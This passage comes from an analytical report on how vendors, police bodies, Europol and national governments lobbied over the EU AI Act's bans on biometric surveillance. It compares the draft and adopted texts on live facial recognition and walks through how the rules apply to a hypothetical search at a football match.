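Campaigners described the same law as a defeat for the industry. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* claims that vendors wanted every technology and practice to remain available and that the Act rejects this. EDRi wrote the guide to encourage people to use the new bans, so it had reason to stress what they achieved. Both accounts can be accurate, since the final list of bans lies between the Commission's draft and Parliament's.

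### Vendors and the application of the law

After the Act passed, vendors could still try to influence how authorities interpreted it. In late 2024 the Commission consulted the public on its guidelines on the bans and on the definition of AI. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, analysed the responses under contract to the Commission. Its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) lists IDEMIA Public Security among the respondents, along with Microsoft, the digital-rights group Access Now and the French data protection authority.

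The consultation received 383 responses. Industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI made up 47.2% of respondents (about 181), civil society organisations 14.1%, public authorities about 8% and citizens 5.74% (about 22). CEPS concluded that the consultation was heavily skewed towards industry and might not represent the people most affected by AI.

The 47.2% includes banks, medical technology companies and many others, so it is not the share of surveillance vendors. On live identification, respondents mostly wanted clearer definitions, with 99 asking for one of "real-time" and 86 for one of "remote biometric identification system", while 54 wanted more guidance on the exceptions or safeguards. Respondents who described systems covered by the ban on scraping faces mostly named Clearview AI, which sells face searches to the police, and PimEyes, a face search engine open to the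 public.

Eurosmart has since obtained a formal advisory role. Article 67 of the Act sets up an Advisory Forum of members from industry, small companies, universities and civil society to advise the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Forum can make recommendations but not decisions. The Commission chose the Forum's members from more than 700 applicants, and Eurosmart announced that Stéphane Gentric, IDEMIA's chief AI scientist, would represent it. A Eurosmart task force of interested member companies coordinates his contributions. Gentric has knowledge of how the systems work that few officials have, but the rules cover his employer's products.

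Vendors also benefited when the EU postponed the duties for high-risk biometric systems to December 2027. Technology companies and lobbying groups had supported the package of changes that included the delay, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics high risk applications*. France and Germany had supported it too.

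## Police forces and governments as lobbyists

Police forces could influence the AI Act from inside the governments that negotiate in the Council, whereas vendors had to write to officials or ask for a meeting. Some police officers work in the national delegations. *Upgrading Europol* (2026), for example, was written by a Greek police officer who has served in Greece's representation to the EU and on working groups of the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The EU's Transparency Register does not cover member states' public authorities, so it does not record police lobbying.

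### The police working group on AI

Police forces also set up a joint group to monitor the AI Act. It grew out of the EU interior ministers' decision in December 2019 to approve an innovation lab within Europol. In an internal progress report, Europol calls the Lab its central measure for being "at the forefront of law enforcement innovation". In 2020, the heads of the member states' offices that deal with Europol created the European Clearing Board to steer the Lab's work. The idea came from Germany, which then held the Council presidency, and from its federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt.

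Most of what the public knows about the Board comes from Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, which draws on internal papers that the London-based civil-liberties group obtained through access-to-documents requests. The Board has one representative from each EU country and each non-EU Schengen country, such as Norway, and is supposed to meet at least twice a year. It can set up Core Groups, which develop investigative tools, and Strategic Groups, which deal with policy. Under the Board's rules, a Strategic Group serves as "a forum to express a law enforcement position on specific topics". The Lab has to join every group and act as its secretariat.

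France and the Netherlands were co-leading the Strategic Group on AI in 2023. The group met at least 19 times between the Commission's proposal and the Act's adoption, about once every two months, and the Act was on the agenda of all but one meeting. In March 2022 its members expected the Council's telecoms working party, where national officials negotiated the text, to devote a meeting to the articles on policing, and they were preparing a "two pager with our position as LEA's" (law enforcement agencies). On 19 April they heard how the working party's meeting had gone, and the July agenda still included an update on the document drafted for it. France chaired the Council's negotiations in the first half of 2022. It is unclear whether France was already co-leading the police group then. If it was, it was helping to write the police position while chairing the talks that the position was meant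 to influence.

A year later the group turned to Parliament. The agenda for 21 March 2023, twelve weeks before Parliament adopted its position, asked members to concentrate on these proposed amendments:

- a ban on biometric categorisation;
- the removal of the police exceptions for live identification;
- a ban on assessing the risk that individuals or groups will offend;
- a ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping;
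- the classification of emotion recognition as high-risk.

The members also planned to compare their governments' positions on the amendments. The agenda lists the police's concerns but not what they wanted instead, so none of the items counts as a demand. The police did not prevent everything on the list, since the final Act bans the scraping of faces with no exception for them and treats most emotion recognition as high-risk. On the other three points, negotiators left the police more room than Parliament had wanted.

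In June 2023 the group discussed how Parliament's text affected its "Position Statements paper". After the political deal, it turned to how the law would be applied. Its agenda for September 2024 included the Commission's guidelines, the work of the AI Board and an expert group on AI run by the Commission's home affairs department. The police were therefore following the interpretation of the bans several months before the Commission published the guidelines.

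### The claim of "important changes"

In a February 2023 planning document, staff of the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a network of EU agencies hosted by Europol's Lab, wrote that the police group's contribution "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes they listed concerned the definition and classification of AI systems, remote biometrics, the use of fingerprint analysis, and exceptions for law enforcement from a duty to publish the AI systems it uses or develops.

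This is a clear example of a change credited to a lobbying group, and no comparable internal document credits a vendor. Statewatch cautions that the papers it obtained are not enough to verify the claim, although they show that the group worked hard to influence the negotiations. The summary of Statewatch's 2025 report *Automating Authority*, which includes the chapter on the Board, goes further and says outright that police lobbying is part of the reason the Act contains so many loopholes. The chapter's more cautious account fits the evidence better.

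The Hub's staff had a motive to exaggerate their results. They had repeatedly asked for a larger budget and for agencies to send them staff, apparently without much success, although the same document notes that the agencies were required to send staff. But the document was marked LIMITE and went to the governments, whose officials had finished negotiating the Council's position only two months before, so some readers would have known if the claim was baseless.

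The claim can only concern the governments' general approach of December 2022, since the trilogues had not begun when the Hub's staff made it. For some of the topics, the timing counts against it. Slovenia's first compromise, from the second half of 2021, had already reworked Articles 1 to 7, which contain the definition of AI, the rule for classifying high-risk systems and the bans. The police were still drafting their two-page paper in March 2022, so it cannot have started those changes, though they may have lobbied their own ministries earlier. Google and the US government also wanted a narrower definition of AI, if that is the definition the Hub's staff meant.

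If the group changed anything, it was most likely the rules on publication. The Commission's draft would have put high-risk systems, including those of the police, in a public EU database. Under the adopted Act, police and migration authorities register their systems in a section of the database that the public cannot see. The articles on this come much later in the draft than the part Slovenia rewrote, and police forces have their own reason to object to a public list, since suspects could learn from it which tools investigators use. Confirming the group's influence would require the position paper, and Statewatch quotes only the agendas.

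### The police chiefs and Europol

The European Police Chiefs, the heads of forces from across the continent who hold a regular convention with Europol, also lobbied in public. On 24 May 2022 they issued a joint declaration calling for specific police exemptions in the AI Act. Statewatch describes the declaration as the public part of a broader, secret effort to undermine protections in the law.

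The declaration came about a month after the police group had discussed the telecoms working party's meeting, and 24 days before France circulated its complete version of the text. It was therefore early enough to have influenced anything that first appeared in June 2022. Its added effect is hard to judge, because most of the governments could already hear the same view from their own police. It may have mattered more for MEPs, who had no such channel and were still deciding on their amendments.

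Europol also lobbied the Commission. At the 2022 meeting where its officials asked the Commission to avoid limits on AI for investigations, they also said that "quality data was needed to train algorithms", according to minutes quoted by Computer Weekly. Europol thus had its own interest as a developer of AI, besides speaking for national forces. Police Chief Magazine's *Policing in an AI-Driven World* describes Europol as an agency that "voices the views of the European law enforcement agencies it serves". In the same month as the police chiefs' declaration, Parliament approved a law that covered, among other things, Europol's role in research and innovation (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022).

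While the police were asking for exemptions, they also offered to check their own use of AI. In March 2022 Europol presented accountability principles for police use of AI, and it later worked on an online questionnaire that forces can use to test whether a tool complies with the Act. The principles are public, but only police can use the questionnaire. Statewatch fears that such self-checks will serve as an argument against outside supervision.

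Statewatch objects that the EU treaties give police agencies no formal role in making laws, though it concedes that their lobbying is hardly surprising. A reasonable defence is that a government writing rules for the police should ask them what the rules would do, as it would consult hospitals on a health law, and that ministers remain answerable for the result. This defence is weaker for a cross-border group that publishes neither its agendas nor its papers, because voters and MEPs cannot tell which parts of a government's position came from the group.

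The European Police Chiefs (2025) have since lobbied for a stronger Europol in a joint statement issued in Krakow on 29 April 2025. A 2026 proposal for a new Europol law, available from the Council of the EU, cites their views in its account of the consultations. Statewatch warns in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that the law would give the agency unprecedented access to personal data, as part of a wider plan to expand the use of AI in policing.

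### What the ambassadors' minutes show

The police group's agendas end at the door of the Council. What governments then asked for is clearest from the Coreper documents that Maggiore and colleagues, journalists at the cross-border newsroom Investigate Europe, obtained. The journalists also spoke to several people present at the negotiations, and in January 2025 they reported these positions:

| Date | Subject | Governments that wanted more freedom for the authorities |
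|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2022 | National security | France, with support at a later meeting from Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria |
| October 2023 | Crime prediction | Spain, followed a month later by Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland |
| 24 November 2023 | Biometric categorisation | France, in a written submission |
| 29 November 2023 | Emotion recognition | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia |
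| Late November 2023 | Crimes that justify live identification | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary |
| Late November 2023 | Prisons and border zones | Greece |

The journalists present France as the leader of this campaign. The evidence for this is strongest on national security, where France spoke first in the strongest terms and eight governments later backed it. France also pushed on categorisation and on the list of crimes. On emotion recognition, Maggiore and colleagues credit French lobbying in general terms, but the positions they quote came from other governments. Nineteen of the 27 governments appear in the table, so a vendor that wanted police to keep these tools would have needed to do little, because many governments already supported this.

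Nobody outside the newsroom can tell how typical the quoted passages are. The article names governments that wanted more freedom for the police and none that wanted less, although Germany, according to EDRi, had dissented on live identification in 2022. The quoted minutes come from November 2022 and the autumn of 2023, after the working party had done most of its drafting, so they cannot confirm or refute the police group's claim about the earlier text. They also don't show whether the police had persuaded a government beforehand.

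The anonymous sources are harder to weigh because readers don't know what each had at stake. An official present at the final trilogue recalled that negotiators reached the bans only at six in the morning, after talking all night, and that they had secured authorisation by an independent national authority. That sounds like a partial success, but the source in Parliament who discussed national security spoke of a defeat. Both may be right, since they were talking about different parts of the law. The journalists' legal conclusions need more caution than the quotations they report. They write that police could now freely target demonstrations with AI surveillance, but Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer quoted in the same article, says that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, since national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

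On 28 November 2023, a day before one of the decisive ambassadors' meetings, the European Network Against Racism published a letter titled *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*. The letter criticised the Council over biometric identification, emotion recognition, predictive policing and national security, all of which appear in the leaked record. Campaigners evidently knew what the governments wanted more than a year before the documents came out.

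The two countries leading the police group both appear in that record as opponents of wider bans. This is equally consistent with officers persuading their governments and with governments that already favoured police AI volunteering to lead the group. Well-organised police did not settle a government's position in Germany, where the federal police helped to found the Clearing Board but the government, a different coalition by 2022, dissented on live identification.

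### Buyers and sellers

Police and border agencies are also the vendors' customers. IDEMIA Public Security counts some 600 government, state and federal agencies among its clients. It worked with Sopra Steria to design the EU's shared Biometric Matching System for eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and migration databases. eu-LISA chose the two companies in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

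The contract gave buyer and seller a shared interest in the law, because strict rules on AI could have made the matching system more expensive for both. In October 2021, while governments were negotiating the Act, eu-LISA listed the use of AI in that system among its current and possible projects. The Act exempts the EU's large databases until 2030, except from the bans in Article 5. This exemption need not have come from lobbying during the negotiations, because the Commission's first draft already contained a more generous one. The bans were probably a minor concern, since travellers who put their fingers on a scanner at a border know that someone is checking them, and most of this work therefore falls outside remote identification.

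Statewatch argues that such contracts, worth billions of euros in total, make public institutions structurally dependent on private companies. Replacing the supplier of a central database is slow and risky, so an agency has its own reasons to oppose rules that would disrupt the product. It may then defend the vendor's interests even if the vendor never asks it to.

eu-LISA publishes a list of its contacts with companies, but this is of little help. eu-LISA's *Transparency Register* (2024) has ten entries between November 2022 and December 2024, among them meetings with Accenture, Fujitsu and the airline association IATA. All ten involved the agency's executive director or deputy. Neither IDEMIA nor Sopra Steria appears, although they were building the matching system at the time and must have dealt with the agency's staff constantly. The register evidently leaves out routine work on existing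 contracts.

Agencies also meet vendors at industry days, where companies present their products. Europol held its first in 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on the bans, so its industry days cannot have shaped Article 5. The border agency Frontex has held them for longer. Both agencies also help decide what the EU's security research programme funds, Frontex under a 2019 law and Europol under its 2022 mandate. An agency that has asked for research into face recognition, for example, has a stake in being allowed to use the results, as do the companies that receive the grants.

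Police demand for AI was uneven. In February 2022 the Commission offered to pay up to half of an €8 million project to assemble data for training police AI, and nobody applied. The consultants EY and RAND Europe found that policing was not a high priority in national AI strategies and that forces made limited use of AI. In a 2021 eu-LISA survey, respondents from authorities in 20 member states considered biometric recognition in investigations "more feasible" and unsupervised live recognition "less feasible". Investigators mostly wanted help with material they already had, such as seized data and recorded images, and did not need vendors to persuade them that searching recorded footage was useful.

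No known document shows a vendor using a police body to influence Article 5. The Clearing Board's rules would have allowed it, because they require Europol's Lab to maintain networks that include companies and to make these networks available to the Board's groups. Statewatch thinks this access matters more for the groups that develop tools than for the group that lobbied on the AI Act. The agendas Statewatch quotes mention no company, but parts of them are redacted and they may not show everyone who attended.

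The best-documented case of a private firm's idea spreading through the security agencies is the consultancy Deloitte's proposal for a "centre of excellence" for AI in policing and migration. Deloitte suggested the centre in a study for the Commission based partly on interviews with officials. eu-LISA took up the idea and asked Deloitte to work out the details, but the plan then seems to have lapsed. No one has linked it to the text of the bans.

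One vendor publicly made its case to police readers. As the trilogues began in 2023, Tony Porter, the chief privacy officer of the face recognition company Corsight, criticised Parliament's bans in *EU’s landmark regulation of AI risks compromising public safety*, an article in the British magazine Police Professional. "Talk of bans is easy, but regulation is the responsible approach," he said. Britain had no vote on the law by then.

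## Live facial recognition in public places

In the summer of 2023, Corsight's privacy officer was arguing for regulation instead of bans. By then, EU officials and politicians had wavered between the two for more than three years. They first considered a temporary ban on face recognition in public places for everyone, and eventually adopted a permanent ban that applies only to the police and has three exceptions.

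### The moratorium of 2020

In January 2020 the news site Euractiv obtained a draft of the Commission's white paper on AI. Stolton reported in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* that the draft raised the possibility of prohibiting face recognition in public spaces for "e.g. 3–5 years", while experts worked out how to assess and manage the risks. The prohibition would have covered companies as well as public authorities, so it was broader than anything the Commission later proposed.

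The Commission was probably never close to adopting the moratorium. The draft contained five options for regulating AI. The moratorium belonged to the second, on public authorities and face recognition, but the drafters thought a combination of the third, fourth and fifth most likely. A newer draft in February left the moratorium out, according to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a reprinted Financial Times article. Someone familiar with the earlier draft told the newspaper that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the idea. Another person said that the "security community" opposed a ban because it considered the technology a good tool.

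Technology companies disagreed about a ban. Reuters' *EU drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared it to using a cleaver instead of a scalpel, while Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, supported the idea. *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the law firm Mayer Brown, linked the removal of the moratorium to concerns from "various stakeholders". Microsoft objected before the moratorium was dropped, so its objection could have contributed. But the insider who gave a reason named the security services and police, and officials had hardly discussed the idea, so they did not need much persuading to drop it.

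The European Commission's final white paper on AI, published on 19 February 2020, accepted remote biometric identification in cases of "substantial public interest", according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, promised a "broad European debate" on when that condition might be met, according to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

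### How a ban entered the first draft

In the consultation on the white paper, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark defended using face recognition in public spaces for important security reasons and under strict conditions. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (Christakis and Becuywe, 2021) cites these submissions from the Commission's impact study.

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of digital-rights groups, launched a European citizens' initiative, an official petition to the European Commission, for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, 116 MEPs from across the political groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on 8 March 2021 in support of calls for such a ban.

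In mid-April a draft of the AI Act leaked, and it contained no ban on remote biometric identification. Forty MEPs asked the Commission to add one, according to *MEPs call on European Commission to ban mass surveillance*, a statement by Patrick Breyer, one of the signatories. A week later the Commission published its proposal, which banned the police from using live identification, with three exceptions. In her reply to Breyer, von der Leyen (2021) wrote that the leaked document did not reflect the Commission's final position. She agreed that unconditional use could make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating. But she thought the technology could help to find missing children or respond to a specific and imminent terrorist threat.

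EDRi, which helped to run the campaign, sees the 2021 ban as a sign that lawmakers were already listening to it. The wording changed after the demand was made, which supports this view. However, a week is little time to rewrite a law, and the newer version may already have existed when the older one leaked. If a letter from MEPs made a difference, it was more likely the one from March.

Participants at a workshop on 26 April 2021, five days after the proposal, discussed why the Commission had stopped short of a full ban. Researchers in Grenoble organised the workshop in association with Microsoft, and those attending included staff from three Commission departments, Europol, police forces, regulators, campaigners and companies. Christakis and Becuywe report two main reasons. Police in several countries thought live identification could be useful, and policing and public order are mainly the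 responsibility of member states. The Commission therefore proposed to make live identification by police illegal except in countries that passed a law allowing it for one or more of the three purposes. Christakis and Becuywe call this an attempt to "nationalise" the debate. The workshop gave Microsoft good access to officials, but only after they had written the proposal.

The first two purposes were searching for potential victims of crime and preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The third was finding suspects in offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years and were among the 32 types listed for the European Arrest Warrant, under which EU countries hand suspects over to one another.

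Commission officials interpreted these purposes broadly in a presentation to experts from interior ministries in May 2021. According to their slides, which Statewatch's *European Commission* describes, the second purpose could cover a vulnerable missing person who urgently needed medication. The police could use the third without an actual arrest warrant, and they could rely on both when looking for a serial offender.

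Governments then widened the exceptions. The Council of the EU's compromise paper of November 2021 clarified that others could also use the systems on behalf of the police. In September 2022, Biometric Update reported that some governments were pushing to add threats to critical infrastructure, such as power stations, and the general approach of December 2022 included these. It also let the police search for suspects in offences outside the arrest-warrant list if these carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, officers could also use the systems to identify people who refused to identify themselves during a check, and prisons and border areas no longer counted as public places.

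Germany was closer to Parliament's position than most other governments were, according to a Euractiv analysis summarised in Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*. The rest of the Council had agreed on wider exceptions before Parliament had a position.

### Why Parliament voted for a full ban

In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed campaigners' demands in a joint opinion on the draft law, calling for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. Computer Weekly's *EU regulators call for ban on biometrics in public spaces* quotes their statement that such systems mean "the end of anonymity in those places".

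Opponents' main legal argument was about proportionality. To find a few people at a railway station, a system has to process the biometric data of everyone who walks through it, and nobody had found a good way to inform all those people or let them exercise their rights. Requiring a judge's approval limits how often the police do this, but each approved search still scans the whole crowd. Opponents therefore held that stricter conditions could not make the practice acceptable. Von der Leyen and several governments argued that a rare and serious danger can justify a short intrusion on many people.

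Later in 2021 Parliament called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. This was a resolution and had no legal force, but it gave campaigners something to hold MEPs to. On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations wrote to MEPs and reminded them of it. Their letter, which ARTICLE 19 (2022), a free-expression group, published, contained three specific demands on the live ban:

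- extend it to private companies and all public authorities;
- include identification from recorded footage;
- delete the exceptions.

Parliament's position of June 2023, adopted thirteen months after the letter, met the first and third demands and most of the second. It left an exception for searches of recorded footage with a judge's permission. This was a much closer match than any vendor achieved.

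Public pressure alone doesn't explain it. The letter claimed over 70,000 signatures for the campaign's petition, well short of the million a citizens' initiative needs before the Commission has to respond. But the organisations could also point to political support. Germany's governing coalition had called for an EU-wide ban, Italy had introduced a moratorium, and Portugal had dropped a bill that would have legalised some of these practices.

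The votes came from the liberals in Renew. Tudorache announced in September 2022 that the group had changed sides. According to Biometric Update's summary of his explanation, Renew had concluded that police exceptions would make control and accountability very difficult. That resembles the campaigners' case against exceptions, but he did not credit them or the data protection authorities. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the rapporteurs started with the least controversial parts of the law and took up biometric recognition only in early October, after Renew had changed sides.

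The timing is therefore consistent with the campaigners having influenced Parliament, where no more powerful actor was pushing for all three of their demands. The data protection authorities had asked for something similar a year earlier, so the two groups probably reinforced each other. This gave the campaigners no power over the governments, whose agreement the law also needed.

### The December 2023 trilogue

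Before their last meeting, negotiators were already discussing whether to allow some live biometric identification in exchange for prohibitions. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes a draft that let police use it to find suspects, but only for certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. These were terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and hostage-taking, several kinds of trafficking, child sexual exploitation and crimes under the International Criminal Court. Police would also have to register the system in a public database and assess its impact on fundamental rights.

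The final trilogue started on Wednesday 6 December. The first session lasted 22 hours and was mostly about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. On Friday the negotiators turned to police use of biometrics. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, Parliament still formally wanted a ban, while the Council was willing to lengthen the list of bans but wanted to concede as little as possible on security.

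During the talks the Council presented a paper headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. It put all the disputed bans into one package. The governments offered a ban on untargeted face scraping, a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, and narrower bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. In return, live identification would keep its three exceptions, and identification from recorded footage would only be classed as high-risk.

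This split Parliament's side. Citing Euractiv, Henning reports that Tudorache supported the governments' demands at least temporarily, fifteen months after announcing that the liberals now supported a ban. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Social Democrats' leader in Parliament. Her party governed Spain, which held the Council presidency and wanted to present a successful compromise. Brando Benifei, the other rapporteur and also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans, and the two sides reached a deal late on Friday.

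Parliament's gains were mostly in other parts of Article 5. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, described a strong clash over biometric categorisation, which MEPs eventually got banned for traits such as race and political opinions. On live identification, MEPs gave up the full ban but got tighter conditions. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described this as a departure from Parliament's June position.

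### What changed between the versions

Parliament's text had no exceptions, so the table compares the other four texts. The adopted wording comes from *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a copy of the Act by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The list of crimes comes from the European Commission's *List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)*, which reproduces Annex II.

| | Commission, April 2021 | General approach, December 2022 | Council paper, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
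|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for victims | Potential victims of crime, including missing children | Potential victims of crime | Victims of abduction, trafficking, or sexual exploitation of women and children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Preventing threats | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Critical infrastructure added | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a present or foreseeable terrorist attack |
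| Crimes for which police may seek suspects | 32 | The same 32, plus other serious offences | 19 | 16 |
| Maximum sentence must be at least | 3 years | 3 years, or 5 for offences not on the list | 4 years | 4 years |
| Who authorises | Court or independent authority | Court or independent authority | Court | Court or independent authority whose decision is binding |
| Deadline for requesting authorisation in urgent cases | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
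| Rights assessment and registration | Article 5 requires neither | Article 5 requires neither | Both, but either can wait in urgent cases | Both, but only registration can wait in urgent cases |

The sentence threshold applies to the maximum sentence that national law allows for the offence, not the sentence a suspect is likely to receive. Maximum sentences vary between countries, so a listed crime may qualify in one country but not in another.

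Computer crime, arson and illicit trafficking in cultural goods were in the Council's paper but not in the adopted Act. The deadline for requesting authorisation in urgent cases fell from 48 hours to 24. The Act also refers to a person "suspected of having committed a criminal offence", whereas the paper covered any natural person whom police wanted to locate for an investigation.

The adopted text is stricter than the paper on some points but looser on others. The paper would have allowed only a court to authorise live identification, but the Act also accepts an independent administrative authority. The Act restored the search for missing persons as a permitted use and dropped the limit to crime victims. It also removed a paragraph giving the Commission "systemic oversight" of police use, including the power to open inquiries.

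Two of the governments' demands from 2022 moved into Recital 33, which is non-binding. According to the recital, serious disruption of critical infrastructure can amount to an imminent threat to life, and officers can still, without prior authorisation, identify someone who refuses to give a name during an identity check.

The paper's section on live identification was probably close to a joint draft by Parliament and the Council, which would explain why so little changed afterwards. According to a note beside it, the wording came from "multiple discussions and input with co-legislators", meaning both institutions. The largest concessions, such as cutting the original list of 32 crimes, were already in that section. Henning's title presents the paper as the governments' wish list, which fits other parts of it.

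The Commission's 2021 proposal already included independent authorisation, which an official at the final trilogue later said negotiators had secured. Parliament's main additions were the fixed deadline, the rights assessment, the registration and the shorter list of crimes.

### The vendors' request

In September 2023 Eurosmart asked lawmakers to return to the Commission's proposal on live identification. The negotiators restored the Commission's structure, a ban with three exceptions that each country may choose to use, but they halved the list of crimes, raised the sentence threshold and added duties for the police. The agreed text differed even more from the Council's version, which the Security Industry Association had asked governments to defend.

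Eurosmart made its request three months before Parliament gave up the full ban, but the exceptions had been in the Commission's text since April 2021 and in the governments' text since December 2022. Eurosmart was therefore asking Parliament to accept exceptions that the governments already wanted.

Some governments, which had more power than the associations, clearly wanted the same thing. Four defended police use in 2020, before the associations wrote anything specific about a ban, and in late November 2023 seven were still seeking a longer list of crimes for which police could use the technology.

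No participant is known to have credited the vendors. When Hendrix asked Bertuzzi whether industry had had a big impact on the final language, Bertuzzi replied that "the bigger lobbyists in Brussels are not companies, they are national governments". On live identification, he described strong pushback from governments. As an example of successful company lobbying, he gave the French AI developer Mistral, which helped to shape France's position on foundation models through a co-founder who had been a state secretary. Bertuzzi, a reporter close to the talks, could evidently spot a company working through a government, but he mentioned no biometric vendor doing so. This is only modest evidence against a decisive role for the vendors, because contacts between a vendor and an interior ministry attract far less attention than Mistral did.

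The vendors' influence is harder to rule out in the exclusion of private use from the ban. Parliament wanted the ban to cover shops, stadiums and other businesses, but the adopted ban covers only law enforcement. The difference mattered commercially to many members of the Security Industry Association. The parts of the ambassadors' leaked minutes that Investigate Europe quoted concern the police and other authorities, so there is less sign that governments cared strongly about private use. But here too, the Commission's first draft had already left private operators out, and the general approach kept them out, so the simplest explanation is that Parliament failed to add them.

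Vendors therefore supported an outcome that would very probably have happened without them. This judgement might change if, for example, a ministry's briefing note were found to repeat a vendor's argument on private use.

### One robbery suspect at a football match

As an example of how the adopted rules work, suppose police in an EU city are looking for a man who robbed a shop. They believe he will attend a football match with 40,000 spectators, and they want to use cameras at the gates to compare the face of everyone who arrives with his photograph.

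The ban applies when police identify people live, for law enforcement, in a place open to the public. It would not apply to a club doing this for its own purposes. The Danish club Brøndby has used live face recognition since 2019 to spot banned supporters outside its stadium. In *AI Act proposal*, Gross (2021), a Commission official, gave national officials this system as an example of a use outside the ban. Data protection law still covers such systems.

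Police need a national law to use live facial recognition in public places, because Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not authorise its use by itself. Without such a law, a live search is illegal whatever the suspect has done. The law must also name the purposes and crimes for which police may use the technology. For example, a country could allow live searches for missing children but not for robbers.

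The crime must also be listed in Annex II, which includes robbery only if it is "organised or armed". If the man threatened the shopkeeper with a knife, the robbery qualifies, provided that national law allows a sentence of at least four years. If he was alone and simply pushed the shopkeeper aside, it does not qualify, even if the maximum sentence is ten years. This second robbery could also have qualified under the governments' 2022 general approach, because its maximum sentence is more than five years.

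The search must then be strictly necessary and proportionate. The police need objective evidence or clear indications to support their request, such as a message from the man mentioning his ticket. A general belief that robbers go to football matches would not be enough. The authority has to weigh the harm of not searching against the consequences for the other 39,999 people. It might reasonably ask why officers cannot wait at his seat or arrest him at home. Gross's slides include an easier case for the police, a credible warning of a terrorist attack at a football match, where an arrest the next day would be too late.

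Police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of the person specifically targeted, so they cannot load their whole list of wanted people. This also helps with accuracy, because the system compares each spectator with only one face. At a hypothetical false match rate of one in 1,000 comparisons, scanning 40,000 spectators would still produce about 40 false alerts and at most one correct one. At one in 100,000, the expected number of false alerts falls to 0.4, but such a strict threshold makes the system more likely to miss the targeted person.

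Before using live facial recognition at a football match, the police must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database. They then send a reasoned request to a court or independent authority, which can limit the search to certain gates and hours. If a tip arrives an hour before kick-off, they may start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. They may also register the system later, but they must already have completed the impact assessment. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

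The police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely because the system signals a match. In practice, an officer would have to stop the person and check their identity. Afterwards, the police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally.

All this is a lot of work for one robber, and many forces would probably choose an ordinary arrest. The rules matter more to forces that want to run live cameras routinely, because each use needs its own purpose and approval.

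### National laws in 2025 and 2026

National parliaments now decide whether to allow live identification, as the Commission intended. They may forbid the police to use the exceptions, or simply pass no law. When the Act was adopted in 2024, EDRi said that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and it feared that the exceptions would encourage governments to do so. It saw strong signs of support for stricter national rules in Austria and Germany.

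Such expectations can quickly become outdated, as they did in Germany. The state of Hesse changed its police law to permit live identification, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began using it, with a judge's approval, to look for particular people in the district around the main railway station. Germany's federal government had earlier been Parliament's closest ally in the Council, but the German states are largely responsible for policing.

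In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and extended police use of face recognition to identify people who attended. Taking part in a banned event was a minor offence punishable by a fine. The offence is not listed in Annex II and falls far below the four-year threshold, so live identification for this purpose would break the Act. Whether Hungary breached the Act depended on whether its system counted as live, since the police could also compare still images afterwards.

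Neither case has led governments to press for changes to the ban. The Commission asked them in May 2025 whether the list in Article 5 needed changing, and most of those present at the meeting saw no need. Nine confirmed this in writing, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Their main reason was a lack of experience with the bans, which had applied for only three months.

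Enforcement has lagged behind the bans. The Act's provisions on fines took effect in August 2025, but according to the Commission's report, the rules on enforcing the bans apply only from 2 August 2026. When the Commission published the report in May 2026, countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the bans. These authorities are also supposed to handle complaints under Article 85, which allows anyone who believes that police have scanned a crowd illegally to ask for an investigation.

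## Where the ban on live identification stops

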